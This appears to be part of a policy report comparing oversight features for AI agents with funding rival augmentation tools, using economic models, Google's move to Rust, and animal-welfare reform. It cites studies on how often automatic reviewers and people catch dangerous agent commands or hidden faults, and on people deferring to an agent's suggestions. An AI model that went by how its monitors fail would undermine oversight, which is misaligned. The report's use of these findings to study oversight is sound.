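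Chance can decide such a contest early. Arthur suggests this may have happened to steam cars. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. He cites later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have done as well or better with equal development.

But luck matters much less if most people prefer the same technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the 1989 article, gives a formula for this case. In the example, if six in ten adopters are of type R and the technologies start level, A wins in all but about one case in 5,000. So if most programmers like delegating work, agents probably didn't win by accident, and a subsidy for augmentation would work against users' preferences.

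### What it costs to close the gap

Once A is 100 ahead, an S adopter needs a payment of 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to choose B, and an R adopter needs 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60. The two types are equally common, so the average is 50, or half the lead. Each person who accepts reduces the lead by one, which makes the next payment slightly smaller. The expected cost of bringing the lead back to 20 is:

0.5 × (100 + 99 + … + 21) = 2,420

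| A's lead at the start | People to pay | Average payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 30.25 | 2,420 |
| 200 | 180 | 55.25 | 9,945 |

Doubling the lead roughly quadruples the cost because the funder has to pay about twice as many people about twice as much. In a locked-in market the lead grows by one with every new adopter, so a funder who waits for 100 more people to choose A has to pay the larger amount. The calculation also assumes that the funder can tell the two types apart. If not, the funder has to pay everyone the higher amount, and the costs rise to 3,220 and 11,745.

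Stopping once A's lead is down to 20 would waste most of the money. S adopters would choose B again without payment, but R adopters would still choose A, and the next few arrivals would probably lock the market into A again. B would have only a 1 in 42 chance of eventually winning. If the funder kept paying R adopters to choose B until B was 21 ahead, it would cost about 205 more on average, and B would win for certain. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy won't revive the trailing technology, while a large one can drive out the leader. Subsidies are therefore difficult to use to keep the two in balance.

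Paying only the S adopters, who already like B, would stop A's lead from growing but wouldn't close it. The R adopters, who make up half of all arrivals, would continue to choose A, so the lead would rise by one about as often as it fell by one. After 1,000 arrivals, the funder would have spent about 20,000, and A would still be about 100 ahead on average, compared with 1,100 without the subsidy. Giving free augmentation tools to people who are already enthusiastic about them could have the same weakness.

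Research can be a better use of money because one improvement benefits every later adopter. If A were 100 ahead and B's makers improved B by 40 for everyone, S adopters would choose B. An improvement of 50 would give B an even chance of winning, and with any improvement above 60, both types would choose B immediately. These improvements are large compared with a taste difference of 10, and they help only if A doesn't improve as well.

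### When research follows the leader

Researchers also tend to work on whichever technology is ahead. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, study this with a model of clean and dirty energy. Scientists choose which kind to improve, and each innovation builds on earlier ones of the same kind. They compare the profits they can expect:

clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

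The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty. η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the energy, L is the number of workers producing it, A is the quality of the existing technology, and α is the share of machines in production. Prices encourage scientists to improve the backward technology, because its output is scarcer and more expensive. The leading technology's larger workforce and higher quality encourage them to improve that one instead. If buyers can easily replace one kind of energy with the other, the leader attracts all the research and moves further ahead.

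A subsidy can reverse this. While it lasts, scientists improve only clean technology. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, they prefer to work on it even without a subsidy.

Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in relative prices. If ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster, provided the environment is still in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research stays clean after the subsidy ends, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently.

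"Temporary" can still mean a long time. The table below applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers, with α at one third, ε at 4, and research improving whichever technology it targets by 2% per period.

| Dirty technology's initial advantage | Periods of subsidy needed | Periods needed to match one period's growth without the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36 | 4 |
| 4 times | 71 | 13 |
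| 8 times | 106 | 33 |

The last column shows the growth lost to the switch. At first, improvements to clean technology add little to total output because most production still relies on dirty technology. Delay widens the gap between the two, so a later switch needs a longer subsidy and brings a longer period of slow growth.

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax to deal with current pollution with a subsidy to change the direction of research. A tax high enough to do both jobs would distort the economy more than necessary. The closest equivalent to a carbon tax for AI would be liability for the harm agents cause.

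### How well the models fit AI

In Arthur's model, adopters choose only once, but people can switch between AI products or use several. Many programmers who use agents also work without them on some tasks, so they have adopted both ways of working. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out. An agent with 50 million users may be hardly more useful to a newcomer than one with 10 million.

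Other simplifications in Arthur's model make challenging a dominant technology look easier than it is. Nobody owns the technologies in the model, but an AI company losing users to a subsidised rival could cut its prices or add the rival's best features. Adopters in the model also ignore the future, but a real firm that expects agents to win may choose one now to avoid switching later. If enough firms do this, the expectation can be self-fulfilling.

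The climate model has a similar limitation. Its subsidy moves every scientist to clean technology, but no foundation could make the leading AI companies stop improving agents. If agents improve by 3% a period and augmentation by 2%, the gap between them keeps growing throughout the subsidy.

But the gap may matter less in AI because agents and augmentation tools can run on the same models. The small firm's tool for checking duplicates would therefore benefit from improvements to the agent's model. The climate model's main results hold even with some spillover of this kind. Augmentation would still be behind in product design, links to other software and users' habits, but these are cheaper to improve than a leading model. LawZero's Scientist AI benefits less from this overlap because it requires a new kind of training.

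How readily users switch between agents and augmentation tools also depends on the task. Both can move customer records, so a subsidy might shift much of that work to augmentation, but cheaper agents could reverse the shift just as quickly. Where people want to learn a skill, demand for augmentation may persist without a subsidy.

### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that the market produces too little pro-worker AI, partly because of path dependence, in which earlier choices limit later ones. Leading AI companies have learned to build automation software and sell it to businesses. Start-ups often build similar products because they depend on these companies as customers or hope that one will acquire them. Automation tools are also ready for sale, while some alternatives would need years of investment.

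Customers' incentives can have the same effect. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value. Workers with scarce skills receive $40 and the owners get $60. Automation reduces the value to $95, but the remaining workers are easier to replace and receive only $30. The owners now get $65, so they gain from a technology that makes the firm less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame a belief among AI researchers that machines should surpass people at everything.

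They propose nine directions for policy. The last column shows where each would act in the two models.

| Direction | What governments would do | How it could help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favour tools that support clinicians and teachers | Creates a large group of adopters |
| Expertise in government | Hire AI specialists to advise agencies | Makes the other measures workable |
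| Research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can make good decisions together | Redirects research |
| Competition for public money | Award prizes for results instead of specifying a product | Redirects research without choosing one design |
| Taxes | Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software | Makes it cheaper to keep people in the work |
| Antitrust | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing | Gives start-ups more room for other business models |
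| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how employers use AI | Brings the preferences of more users into the choice |
| Intellectual property | Give people more control over the use of their expertise as training data | Makes some automation more expensive |
| Licensing | Let less specialised staff do more with the help of AI | Increases the market for augmentation tools |

Of these, public spending, grants and prizes come closest to the subsidies in the models. The tax change would apply across the whole economy, but it would favour all labour, not just augmentation, so a firm could respond by hiring more people to supervise agents. The licensing change could also help agents if a hospital used a nurse with an agent in place of a doctor.

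### The money behind contesting

LawZero is the best-funded organisation in this report that is developing an alternative to agents. It started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. Its donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped start Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero then had 15 staff, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million, LawZero reports.

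Governments then offered much more. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September they committed what LawZero (2026) describes as "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, or roughly US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

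This is hard to compare with spending on agents, because companies use the same models and data centres for agents and other products. One start-up's funding gives some sense of scale. Advanced Machine Intelligence, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is about 34 times what LawZero had at launch and around five times the most LawZero can receive from the two governments. However, Advanced Machine Intelligence aims to build AI that can navigate the real world, so its funding is weak evidence about the market for office or coding agents.

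Public budgets are also much larger than LawZero's. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development from 2022 to 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. One per cent of that annual spending would match LawZero's launch funding.

Not all of LawZero's money counts as backing a rival to agents, because Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guardrail for them. In Arthur's model, better research increases what B, the rival technology, offers each adopter, but it has no effect until B is available to adopt.

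### What a protected niche can achieve

A rival can be useful without winning the whole market. In cotton spinning, two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton grades. Arthur explains that both machines kept their customers because mills had access to different cotton.

Augmentation could survive in a similar way where people need to make the decisions themselves. A niche is also cheaper to win if its users care mainly about what others in their field choose. Hospitals, for instance, may benefit more from tools that other hospitals use than from tools that are popular with programmers. In the worked example, cutting A's lead to 20 would cost 305 if A led by 40 among hospitals, compared with 2,420 if it led by 100 in a single large market.

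Health care and education are promising niches because governments already pay for much of both. In 2023, US government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending. Public money covers 92% of spending on American schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid could set payments for nurse practitioners who use AI tools to deliver care.

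The spread of electronic health records shows how powerful such spending can be. In 2009, Congress introduced financial incentives and penalties to encourage hospitals to adopt electronic records. About 10% of hospitals had them at the time, and nearly all did within a decade. But these records were mostly competing with paper, which wasn't improving. Augmentation tools would have to compete with agents that are improving quickly and may offer larger savings on staff.

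A protected niche would reduce exposure to agents in that field and let makers of rival tools improve them through everyday use. It would also keep some professionals in the habit of making decisions, which could help if agents turned out to be less safe than expected. Agents would take about as many actions outside the niche as before. The small firm would benefit only if someone adapted a hospital or school tool for ordinary office work.

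The niche might also need permanent support. In Arthur's model, paying only S adopters keeps half of all new users on B, but the payments never end. Support is more likely to be temporary if users in the niche have special needs that AI agents can't easily meet, as the mule's customers did, or if the rival's makers use the time to build a better product.

### Can governments choose the direction?

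Gans finds no clear link between the nine policies and a specific market failure. Governments had a reason to act on fossil fuels because polluters didn't pay for the damage they caused. He argues that it is unclear what the market has priced wrongly in AI. He sees the policies as mostly unobjectionable measures that the three economists would like anyway.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up his criticism in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). It argues that officials know too little to choose between technologies, while businesses have more current and detailed information. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service, even though the machines had looked like a threat to tellers. Spreadsheets created new careers in financial analysis, and satellite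 navigation helped launch ride-hailing. A government that had designed technology around existing jobs might have prevented some of these changes.

These examples are strong evidence against confident forecasts about jobs. They are less relevant to contesting as a safety strategy, which depends on how much harm people cause compared with agents. But without direct evidence of this, a government that backed augmentation on a large scale for safety reasons would be guessing.

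Gans's question about market failure has two plausible answers, the first of which is harm to outsiders. When the small firm's agent exposed 400 customers' email addresses, the customers suffered most of the damage, and the firm may never have paid for it. This resembles pollution, and the most direct remedy is to make the firm or the agent's maker pay. The climate model gives a reason to fund research as well, because a price on harm alone is an inefficient way to redirect research.

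The second is the benefit that early users create for others. People who try an immature technology help its makers improve it, but later users don't pay them for this, so too few people try it. Arthur considers having governments give early users limited rights to compensation, but narrow rights would be easy to avoid, and broad ones could block other people's research. He also considers having governments pay for the exploration themselves, but warns that a technology's eventual worth is hard to know and that exploring many technologies is expensive. His model shows that a market can lock in the worse technology, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a market has done so.

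Leaving the choice to the market isn't fully neutral when the government is already one of the largest customers. A public hospital has to buy some kind of AI tool or none, and tax rules already affect whether it is cheaper to hire staff or buy software. Officials still need to know what they are buying, and prizes would help by letting them set a goal, such as fewer diagnostic errors, and pay whoever achieves it, even if the winner uses an agent. Acemoglu and colleagues note a political problem with such contests. In China, most of the subsidised companies that compete in favoured industries eventually fail, and it isn't clear that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

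## Whether the two strategies help or hinder each other

A hospital that buys augmentation tools for its nurses will probably still use agents for billing, and the makers of those agents will keep adding oversight features. The two strategies therefore tend to run at the same time, and each can change how well the other works.

### How one strategy can hinder the other

Better oversight features make agents more attractive to people who might otherwise leave. In the example used for Arthur's model, type S adopters prefer augmentation by 10, and agents lock in once they lead by more than 20 adopters. Suppose the features make agents worth 4 more to everyone. Type S adopters now prefer augmentation by only 6, so agents lock in at a lead of more than 12, while augmentation needs a lead of more than 28 to lock in. If the two start level, the chance that agents win rises from 50% to 69%. Peltzman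 worried that drivers of safer cars would take more risks, and there is a similar worry that users of safer agents will stop looking for alternatives.

Successful shaping also leaves less harm for contesting to prevent. In the first section's example, moving 20,000 actions to augmentation prevents $1,200 of harm, because people cause 4 cents of harm per action and agents cause 10. But if better plans and prompts first raise the catch rate to 80%, agents also cause only 4 cents of harm per action, and moving actions to augmentation prevents no harm. Total harm is still much lower than with contesting alone ($4,000 against $8,800), but the safety case for funding a rival is weaker.

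Safety rules can also favour large companies. Suppose a compulsory test costs $1 million per product. The maker of an agent with 10 million users pays 10 cents per user, while the maker of an augmentation tool with 10,000 users pays $100.

Contesting can hinder shaping too. The people most likely to choose an augmentation tool are probably also the most likely to demand better oversight from agents, so if they switch, agent makers lose their most exacting customers. The promise of a rival can also give lawmakers a reason to delay legislation.

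### How one strategy can help the other

Shaping can make careless use of agents slower and more expensive. An agent loses some of its advantage in speed and price over an augmentation tool if it has to stop at checkpoints or if its maker has to pay for the damage it does.

Makers of augmentation tools can also reuse features developed for agents, such as logs, undo and shared plan editors like Cocoa's. When the small firm's manager mistakenly merged two strangers' records using an augmentation tool, a rollback point would have fixed the error just as well as it fixed the agent's.

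Some oversight features may keep people in practice at judging the work, which they would need to do if they switched to augmentation. Correcting an agent's plan requires a person to think about the task, but someone whose agent has an automatic reviewer may go for days without making a decision. In Anthropic's experiment, automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so the safety features that work best against obvious dangers may do the least to keep people ready to switch.

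Backing a rival can help efforts to add safety features to dominant agents by showing what is possible. American judges struck down several early car safety standards partly because hardly anyone had used the technology yet, and a working rival supplies evidence from actual use. A rival also gives regulators a fallback. A health ministry can more easily forbid agents from deciding which patients to treat first if nurses already have another tool that helps them decide.

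### Hardening C++ while writing new code in Rust

Software engineers have used both strategies against memory safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. For example, a program might reserve space for ten items and then write an eleventh over whatever comes next. Attackers can use such bugs to take control of a device. The programming languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these bugs. Rust, a newer language, rejects many of them before the program runs and checks for others while it runs.

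Google (2025) describes a "two-pronged approach" for a company with roughly a billion lines of C++. Its developers write new code in memory-safe languages wherever possible and add protections to existing C++. In this report's terms, adding protections is shaping, and writing new code in memory-safe languages is contesting.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes one such protection, a set of automatic checks in the standard C++ library. A program that tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten now stops instead of corrupting its memory. The checks slowed Google's services by only 0.30% on average and exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and fixing these reduced one common type of crash by 30%. But these out-of-bounds errors accounted for only 40% of the memory safety exploits Google traced to real attacks over a decade, and the company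 accepts that C++ will not become fully memory-safe.

Contesting went furthest in Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 the Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages (Rust, but also Java and Kotlin) for new code and left most of the old code alone.

| Year | Memory safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
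| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |

The first two counts come from Google (2022) and the third from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The fall is especially important because memory safety bugs tend to be severe. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's reported vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones.

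Google was also hardening Android's C and C++ code and searching it more thoroughly for bugs during these years, so the new languages were not solely responsible for the fall. Google argues that the hardening tools alone don't explain it, because other projects that used them saw no comparable change. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the company that made the decision, and there was no version of Android without Rust to compare against.

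### Why changing only new code was enough

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, yet the number of vulnerabilities had fallen by more than four fifths. The explanation is that bugs are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, so if each remaining bug has the same chance of discovery every year, the number left falls exponentially:

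share of bugs left after t years = e^(−t/λ)

Here λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. Google uses 2.5 years in its simulation. At that value, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Suppose a team writes a million lines of C++ a year for ten years, then switches to writing a million lines of Rust a year. Assume for simplicity that the Rust has no memory safety bugs and that nobody changes the old code except to fix it.

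| Years after the switch | Share of code still in C++ | Memory safety bugs, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 67% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |

After five years, two thirds of the code is still in C++, but 86% of the bugs are gone. If the team had instead rewritten the older half of its original code, it would have removed only about 12% of the bugs, because that half had few left.

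The result depends on how long bugs survive. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured this in 11 open-source projects. Bugs survived four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years for the browser project Chromium to seven for the encryption library OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. At that four-year average, 29% of the bugs in the example would remain after five years.

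Real teams also switch more slowly. In Google's simulation, the code base doubles every six years and the move to memory-safe languages takes ten years. The number of vulnerabilities still falls sharply by the end, even though there is more unsafe code than at the start.

Old code may be less safe than these figures imply, because they leave out undiscovered bugs. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. If AI makes old code easier to search, attackers may find more such bugs, and hardening that code becomes more valuable.

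### What hardening and Rust did for each other

Hardening protected Android from a bug that Rust had not prevented. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. In 2025 the Android team found a memory safety bug in one of its Rust components before it reached a public release. Vander Stoep explains that Android's hardened memory allocator, which places inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory, had already made the bug impossible to exploit. The allocator also turned a silent error into a visible crash, which helped engineers find the bug.

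This was the only such bug in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat favors Rust because people have had longer to search the older code, but the difference is still huge.

Rust's own libraries need work too. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, and that code without "unsafe" blocks could trigger some of them.

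Hardening can also make it easier to leave C++. Google is changing its C++ so that every access to a block of memory has a bounds check, which brings it closer to Rust. Google expects this to make the two languages easier to combine and perhaps eventually to allow automatic translation. Its security team has since used AI to translate giflib, a C image library, into Rust. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

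The rival languages also helped the effort to make C++ safer. Java, Python, Go and Rust all checked bounds by default before Google added the checks to its C++, so Google was copying a feature that rivals had already shown to be practical. Code in a safe language also needs fewer protections around it. After Chromium's developers moved its QR code generator to Rust, they could remove the sandbox that had contained it, and the generator ran 20 times faster.

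Little evidence suggests that hardening slowed the adoption of Rust at Google. After subtracting the code they deleted, Android's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025. But Google has the resources for both strategies, and it decides for its whole code base. A smaller company might add the hardening checks, which take little effort, and conclude that it had done enough.

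Besides being safer, Rust saved Android's developers time. They had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often when they wrote them in Rust, and their colleagues spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. Augmentation, by contrast, usually doesn't save time for people who could hand the whole job to an agent.

### Cage-free eggs and substitutes for animal products

Animal advocates have argued about the same choice for decades. Some campaign to shape animal farming through reforms, such as moving hens out of cages. Others want to contest it by replacing animal products, for instance with plant-based meat or meat grown from animal cells.

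The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that reforms entrench the industry, because consumers who hear about better conditions may conclude that farmers now treat animals well and feel comfortable buying the products. He also thinks that welfare campaigns reinforce the idea of animals as property, whose economic value comes before their interests. Defenders of reform reply that it creates momentum, because each victory gives people reason to think that others care about animals and that change is possible.

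Some studies of behaviour support the reply. After media coverage of a 2008 California ballot measure against cages, shoppers in San Francisco and Oakland bought more cage-free and organic eggs and fewer of other kinds. But they were still buying eggs, so this is evidence that reform leads to more reform, and offers little evidence about whether it leads to replacement.

Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) tested the two arguments directly in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*. They randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read an article about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, an article about hens in cages, or an article about traffic jams. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for measures such as banning factory farms and slaughterhouses.

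| Article | Opposition to animal farming, compared with the traffic article | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free promises | +0.14 | −0.07 to +0.35 |
| Hens in cages | +0.23 | +0.03 to +0.44 |

The article about reform did not clearly raise opposition to farming, but the interval also mostly excludes the drop in opposition that Francione's argument predicts. People who read the article were less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmers treat animals well, the opposite of what he expected. Their support for further reforms was also slightly higher, by 0.19 points, though this result came from an exploratory analysis and was only just statistically significant.

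The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because one short article can't reproduce the effect of years of buying eggs with a reassuring label. Such attitudes may also be shallow. Earlier surveys found about 40% of Americans would ban slaughterhouses, but only 7.9% supported a ban when researchers showed them arguments for and against, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*.

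*The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with 1,502 Americans. Reading about cultured meat or realistic plant-based meat reduced opposition to animal farming by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but reading about simpler plant-based food had no such effect. Those who read about the new technology may have expected it to solve the problem without bans. So in these two experiments, contesting hindered shaping rather than the reverse.

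Cage-free reform has meanwhile spread quickly. Caged hens laid about 76% of American eggs in 2021, as Informa Markets reports in *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. By May 2026, about 48% of laying hens were cage-free, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. *2026 Eggsposé*, a report by the campaign group The Humane League, states that ten states have passed cage-free laws. The reforms reduce the harm to each hen but not the number of hens, which is still around 300 million.

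Replacement has done worse. American shops sold $1 billion of plant-based meat and seafood in 2025, 10% less than the year before, and $2.7 billion of plant-based milk, 2% less, according to AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*. Believer Meats, one of the best-funded companies growing meat from cells, shut down late that year, according to IFT's *Alt-Meat’s Long Game*. Worldwide, though, sales of plant-based food rose 3% in 2025, according to Green Queen's *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025*.

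Cage-free reform probably isn't the main reason the substitutes are struggling, although this contrast might look like entrenchment. The reform changes how farmers keep hens and does nothing to make beef or cow's milk more acceptable, yet sales of their plant-based versions still fell. Price, taste and worries about processed food are more likely causes. A better test would compare sales of egg substitutes in states with and without cage-free laws.

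### Which features carry over to AI agents

Android's developers could adopt Rust one component at a time because they had invested in making it work with C++. If they had needed to rewrite the whole system first, they would have waited years for any benefit. Google also gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve Rust's compatibility with C++.

In principle, people can adopt augmentation one task at a time too. In the small firm, an agent could export the customer records, pass the 140 possible duplicates to an augmentation tool for the manager to decide, and then load the results. This works only if the agent hands over its work in a form the other tool can read and accepts the manager's decisions afterwards. If the agent's maker doesn't allow that, the manager has to choose one product for the whole job. A rule requiring agents to share their plans, logs and saved states in a common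 format would therefore help both strategies.

But a rival can fail even when people can adopt it piece by piece. Shoppers can replace meat one meal at a time, yet American sales of plant-based meat are falling. Part of the difference is that a component written in Rust usually stays in Rust, whereas a shopper chooses again at every meal. Augmentation is closer to the shopper's case, because a manager who used it carefully on Monday can give the same task to an agent on a busy Friday. An employer could make the choice last longer by deciding that staff must always handle certain tasks themselves, much as Google decided for its developers.

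Android's experience with old code applies poorly to AI agents. Its vulnerabilities fell quickly because the remaining C++ became safer each year as people fixed it. An agent's actions are new every time, so there is no old stock of actions that becomes safer with age. The nearest equivalent to Android's new code is the small set of tasks that cause most of the damage. If a tenth of an agent's tasks cause half of its harm, moving only those tasks to the rival approach halves the harm.

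The egg laws raise the cost of keeping hens but not the cost of making a plant-based substitute, so any effect they have on relative prices favors the substitute. AI laws may raise the rival's costs too. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so an augmentation tool for screening job applicants could face the same duties as an agent. New York's law is easier on small rivals because it covers only developers with large revenues.

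Harris's finding about cultured meat suggests a risk for organisations such as LawZero. If legislators believe that AI without goals will soon make agents safe or unnecessary, they may feel less urgency about prompts, checkpoints and incident registers. LawZero can reduce this risk by presenting Scientist AI as a guardrail that agents need now, as well as a possible replacement for them.

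## Comparing the two strategies for a given risk and a given actor

Someone with one budget or one team of engineers often has to choose between improving agents and building a rival. To decide, they can use the harm identity to calculate the share of use a rival would have to win to prevent as much harm as a better oversight feature.

### The break-even share

Agents currently cause N × p × (1 − c) × s of harm a year. A better feature raises the catch rate from c to c′ on all agent use, so it prevents:

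N × p × s × (c′ − c)

A rival takes over a share θ of that use. People make mistakes with the rival too, so let k be the harm they cause per action, as a fraction of what agents cause with their present safeguards. The rival then prevents:

N × p × s × θ × (1 − c) × (1 − k)

The two amounts are equal when:

θ = (c′ − c) / ((1 − c) × (1 − k))

In the first section's example, better plans and prompts raise the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.8. People cause 4 cents of harm per action and agents cause 10, so k is 0.4. The break-even share is 100%, so the rival would have to replace agents completely to do as well as the better plans and prompts.

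The cases below assume that k is 0.2. Nobody has measured k for people and agents doing the same live work.

For plainly dangerous commands, the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% and the automatic reviewer caught 89%:

θ = (0.89 − 0.136) / (0.864 × 0.8) ≈ 1.09

The reviewer prevents 87% of the harm that got past the testers, while replacing every agent with the rival would prevent only 80%. The rival would need 109% of the market to match the reviewer, which is impossible. It could match the reviewer only if k were below about 0.13.

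The result is very different for faults that reviewers hardly ever see. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three automatic reviewers on changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes. The best reviewer found 3.9% of them and the worst 1.3%. AI reviewers tended to comment on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing or untrue. Suppose nobody catches such faults now and a new feature catches 5%:

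θ = 0.05 / (1 × 0.8) = 0.0625

A rival with 6.25% of use would prevent as much harm. However, people originally found all 1,912 concerns, so this case applies only where nobody reads the files carefully.

Many faults lie in between. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an agent sometimes wrote code with a defect that the available checks missed. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Their overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. If a feature that gave users such feedback produced the same rise, the break-even share would be 41%. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the rise may have come from practice.

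The rule treats all actions as equally harmful. If a tenth of an agent's tasks cause half of its harm, a rival would need to handle only an eighth of those tasks, or 1.25% of all tasks, to cover 6.25% of the harm.

### How much growth would cancel the gain

For plainly dangerous commands, agent use would have to grow almost eightfold (0.864 / 0.11 ≈ 7.9) to cancel the automatic reviewer's gain. If a feature catches 5% of hidden faults, growth of about 5% would cancel its gain.

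Eightfold growth may not take long. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would increase eightfold in less than eight months. The number of actions may be growing even faster, because more users are giving Codex long tasks and over 10% run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Growth is slower by other measures, such as the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding agent activity, which Anthropic reports has more than doubled since late 2025.

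Most of this growth would presumably happen whichever strategy people chose. It increases total harm but doesn't change the break-even share, because N appears on both sides. Growth counts against a feature only if the feature causes it. Even if auto mode caused all of the 25% increase in pull requests among its business users, and dangerous commands increased by the same proportion, harm from those commands would still fall by 84%.

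Growth in agent use is harder on a rival, which has to attract new users just to keep its share. If agent use grows fivefold and the rival doesn't grow, a 6.25% share falls to about 1.3%.

### Chance of success, cost and duration

A feature that works may still cost too much or disappear with the next model. To allow for this, multiply the harm each project would prevent in a year by its chance of success and the number of years the gain would last, then divide by its cost. The share the rival needs becomes:

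θ × (feature's chance × years / cost) / (rival's chance × years / cost)

The break-even share for the coding defects is 41%. This example assumes that each project costs $3 million. The feature has a 50% chance of success and lasts one year, because models change quickly. The rival has a 10% chance of success and lasts five years. The feature's better odds and the rival's longer life cancel out, so the break-even share is still 41%. The table changes one input at a time.

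| Input | Range | Share the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current harm the feature prevents | 5% to 87% | 6% to 109% |
| Cost of the rival | $1 million to $9 million | 14% to 123% |
| How long the feature lasts | 3 months to 2 years | 10% to 82% |
| Rival's chance of success | 20% to 5% | 20% to 82% |
| k | 0.1 to 0.6 | 36% to 82% |

Which strategy is better depends most on the kind of fault. The range for that factor has some basis in experiments, while the other ranges are guesses. Backing the rival becomes more expensive the longer an actor waits, because the agents' lead keeps growing.

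k has a moderate effect in the table but could overturn the answer. At 0.9 the rival would need 327% of the market, and above 1 it would do more harm than the agents it replaced.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that k is low. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a coding agent and asked them to analyse some data and recommend a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

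Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. But if people follow an augmentation tool's bad suggestions just as readily, they will let its errors through and k will be high.

### What each actor can change

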